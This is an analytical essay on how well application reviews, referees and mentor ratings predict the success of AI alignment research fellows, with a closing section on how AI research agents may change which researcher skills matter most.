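The evidence on references is limited. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at who wrote the references for 86 fellows in the ninth cohort, not at what the referees wrote. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. Those with an academic referee in machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. Half of what mentors rated was knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, and applicants who already worked at a safety organisation would have had an advantage on both, so the results don't show that machine learning professors are bad judges. Knowing whether a fellow had a referee from a safety organisation also didn't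 improve predictions of mentors' ratings beyond the scores that reviewers had already given the application.

### What mentors' ratings measure

All these comparisons depend on mentors' ratings being a good measure of research performance. Mentors score fellows on skill in their area, ability to carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. If the scores were unrelated, no single factor would account for much more than a quarter. Good researchers may really be better at all four, but mentors who are pleased with a fellow are also likely to give high marks for everything.

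The ratings also can't show whether the fellows are getting better. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, while completed applications rose from 878 for the seventh to 1,296 for the ninth. The fellowship takes the stable ratings as a sign that changing the selection process does little for quality. But mentors probably compare fellows with others they have supervised recently, in which case the average would stay the same even if every fellow improved.

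There seems to be no published test of whether mentors' ratings predict what fellows do later, but in a rough comparison for one cohort, mentors were probably too optimistic. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that mentors thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could achieve a paper at a top conference. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 33 of the 51 fellows listed for that cohort (65%) had a publication of any kind by 2026. The lists do not cover exactly the same people, because anyone who returned for a later programme is counted in the later cohort. Mentors were also judging what fellows could achieve, not predicting what they would.

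### Later publications

In the same analysis, MATS tried to predict from applications which fellows would publish. Given a random pair of fellows, one who published and one who did not, the model gave the published fellow the higher score 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. MATS calls this a moderate signal but warns that the figures are probably too high because it built and tested the model on the same people.

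This warning should be stronger. In the ninth cohort, the model had about nine inputs and 87 fellows, 13 of whom had published. By a rough calculation, a model given nine columns of random numbers would score about 75% in a group of this size, and the model given the real applications scored 75%. The other cohorts were smaller, one with only 21 fellows, so chance could produce even higher scores there. The results are equally compatible with applications predicting publication fairly well and with applications not predicting it at all.

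A fellow's earlier publication record made the largest contribution in the two cohorts where reviewers scored it, and MATS recommends keeping it. This is reasonable, mainly because productive researchers tend to stay productive in every other field where people have measured output.

It will take several years to learn more, because fellows need time to publish. In the sixth cohort, 76% of fellows had published after about two years, compared with 14% in the ninth after about six months. The near-zero correlation between research-plan scores and publications in the ninth cohort is therefore almost no evidence yet on whether good plans lead to good research. However, the scores predicted publication no better in the seventh and eighth cohorts, which had had more time.

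The largest gap in this evidence is that the fellowship followed only the people it admitted. Grant programmes are even less well documented, because no alignment funder seems to have published a comparison of reviewers' scores with what applicants later achieved. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that student organisers' interview scores did not predict who stayed involved after a discussion programme. Staying involved in a student group is very different from doing good research, so this is at most a reason to check interview scores before relying on them. No study seems to have followed the citations of individual alignment researchers over time. *Mind the Gap!* comes closest, but it examined who had worked together rather than whose work others had used.

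### The case for careful selection

Even if prediction is difficult, a funder may gain a lot from choosing carefully, provided that the best researchers are much better than the rest. Daniel and Todd make this case for research in general. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's summary for an organisation that gives career advice, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

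- A few scientists account for a large share of past output and citations.
- Luck explains some of this, and a funder cannot select for luck.
- Output also depends on several abilities that multiply one another, and some of those can be estimated in advance. Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications, and early-career performance predicts lifetime publications.
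- Expected future output is therefore still heavy-tailed in science, though less so than past output.
- Employers in such fields should spend a great deal on advertising posts and choosing among applicants.

This argument is broadly right, but one practical claim seems too strong. According to the summary, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in a field like science could make someone's expected output several times higher. If output follows a log-normal distribution with a σ of 1, a researcher at the 95th percentile of output produces 2.2 times as much as one at the 80th. If the percentiles instead refer to a predictor that has a correlation of 0.5 with log output, expected output is only 1.5 times as high. A threefold difference with such a predictor would require a σ of about 2.7, and the top 1% of researchers would then produce most of the total output.

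Several commenters on the original post argued that citations exaggerate differences in research quality, because so many go to whichever paper is already best known. One thought a funder should not pay 1,000 times as much for a researcher who gets 1,000 more citations, because the next-best person's work would probably be only slightly worse, and the best researchers would use it anyway. The summary itself says that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not. Daniel and Todd replied that outcomes are what matter in the end, whatever their cause.

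This reply does not settle the matter for alignment, because a researcher's value depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose two groups are close to discovering the same method for detecting deception in AI models, and one publishes a month before the other. The first group may get nearly all the citations, even though without it the field would have had the method only a month later. A month could matter if AI companies are about to release a dangerous system, but usually it would not. The gap in value between researchers may be larger on neglected problems, where nobody else would have made the discovery for years.

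Multiplying abilities together also does not guarantee a heavy tail. One commenter multiplied two factors, each with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like IQ scores, and found that the top 1% accounted for only 1.6% of the total. The gain from selection depends on how much output varies. Using the formula from the previous section, an employer who admits the top 5% of applicants on a predictor with a correlation of 0.3 gets 1.8 times the average output if σ is 1, but only 1.2 times if σ is 0.3. Nobody knows σ for alignment research, partly because there is no agreed measure of output.

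Commenters also offered some evidence that experts can predict success. A Canadian programme rates inventions for a small fee, and many inventors try to sell their ideas despite a poor rating, so the ratings can be checked against results. One commenter reported that 55% of the inventions with the highest rating succeeded commercially and none of those with the lowest did. Another added that the raters could identify the top 2% but hardly distinguished among the next 18%. An existing invention is probably easier to judge than a researcher's future work. But this test is better designed than any study of alignment applicants, because inventors with poor ratings were free to go ahead.

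For alignment, the argument supports spending more on selection when each place has many applicants and a mistake is expensive. A fellowship with 2,200 applicants for 120 places meets the first condition, and a company that gives each researcher computing worth hundreds of thousands of dollars meets the second. The argument does not support putting much effort into ranking the last few candidates, because the available predictors are weakest there.

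### Research with AI agents

The evidence on choosing researchers comes from a time when people did most of the work themselves. OpenAI estimates that when its staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% of them without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. The Rundown AI reports that for tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

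Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a trained model). Researchers at OpenAI also criticised the agents' judgement about research. They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, that they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

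If a researcher has to clear each of Shockley's hurdles to succeed, agents could change which researchers do best. Suppose Lena has a 20% chance of choosing a problem worth solving and a 90% chance of getting the code to work, while Marek's chances are 40% and 30%. Lena succeeds in 18% of her projects and Marek in 12%. If agents raise both researchers' chance of getting the code to work to 95%, Lena succeeds in 19% and Marek in 38%. An employer who had chosen between them by their earlier records would have hired Lena, who now succeeds half as often as Marek.

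Judgement about which problems to study therefore probably matters more now than it used to, at least until agents are good at that too. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. When the scientists were developing a specific research question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. When they were exploring possible directions, they often asked the model to propose some. Scientists therefore already share the work of choosing what to study with AI, and being good at it may not stay valuable.

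Skill at checking results is also likely to become more important. The scientists in that study followed up on about a third of their requests, to clarify, check or revise the output, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. OpenAI's recent work in mathematics shows how much checking can be needed. After releasing results from an internal model on October 6, 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Errors may be harder to find in alignment, because many experiments have no equivalent of a proof that a computer can check.

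AI agents could narrow or widen the differences between researchers. Suppose output is judgement multiplied by skill at carrying out the work, the two are independent, and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 0.7. The top 1% of researchers would then account for about 9% of output. If agents made everyone equally good at carrying out the work, that share would fall to about 5%, and selecting researchers carefully would bring smaller gains. But people with good judgement could also use agents to pursue many more of their ideas, which would increase their lead. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers already ran at least four agents at once at the busiest point of an average day.

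Besides distorting paper counts, AI tools make existing evidence go out of date faster. MATS studied the programming test in cohorts that started before agents could do most of the programming, so even a perfect study of those fellows might not apply to the next group. It takes about two years to see what a fellow publishes, but the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months of 2026.
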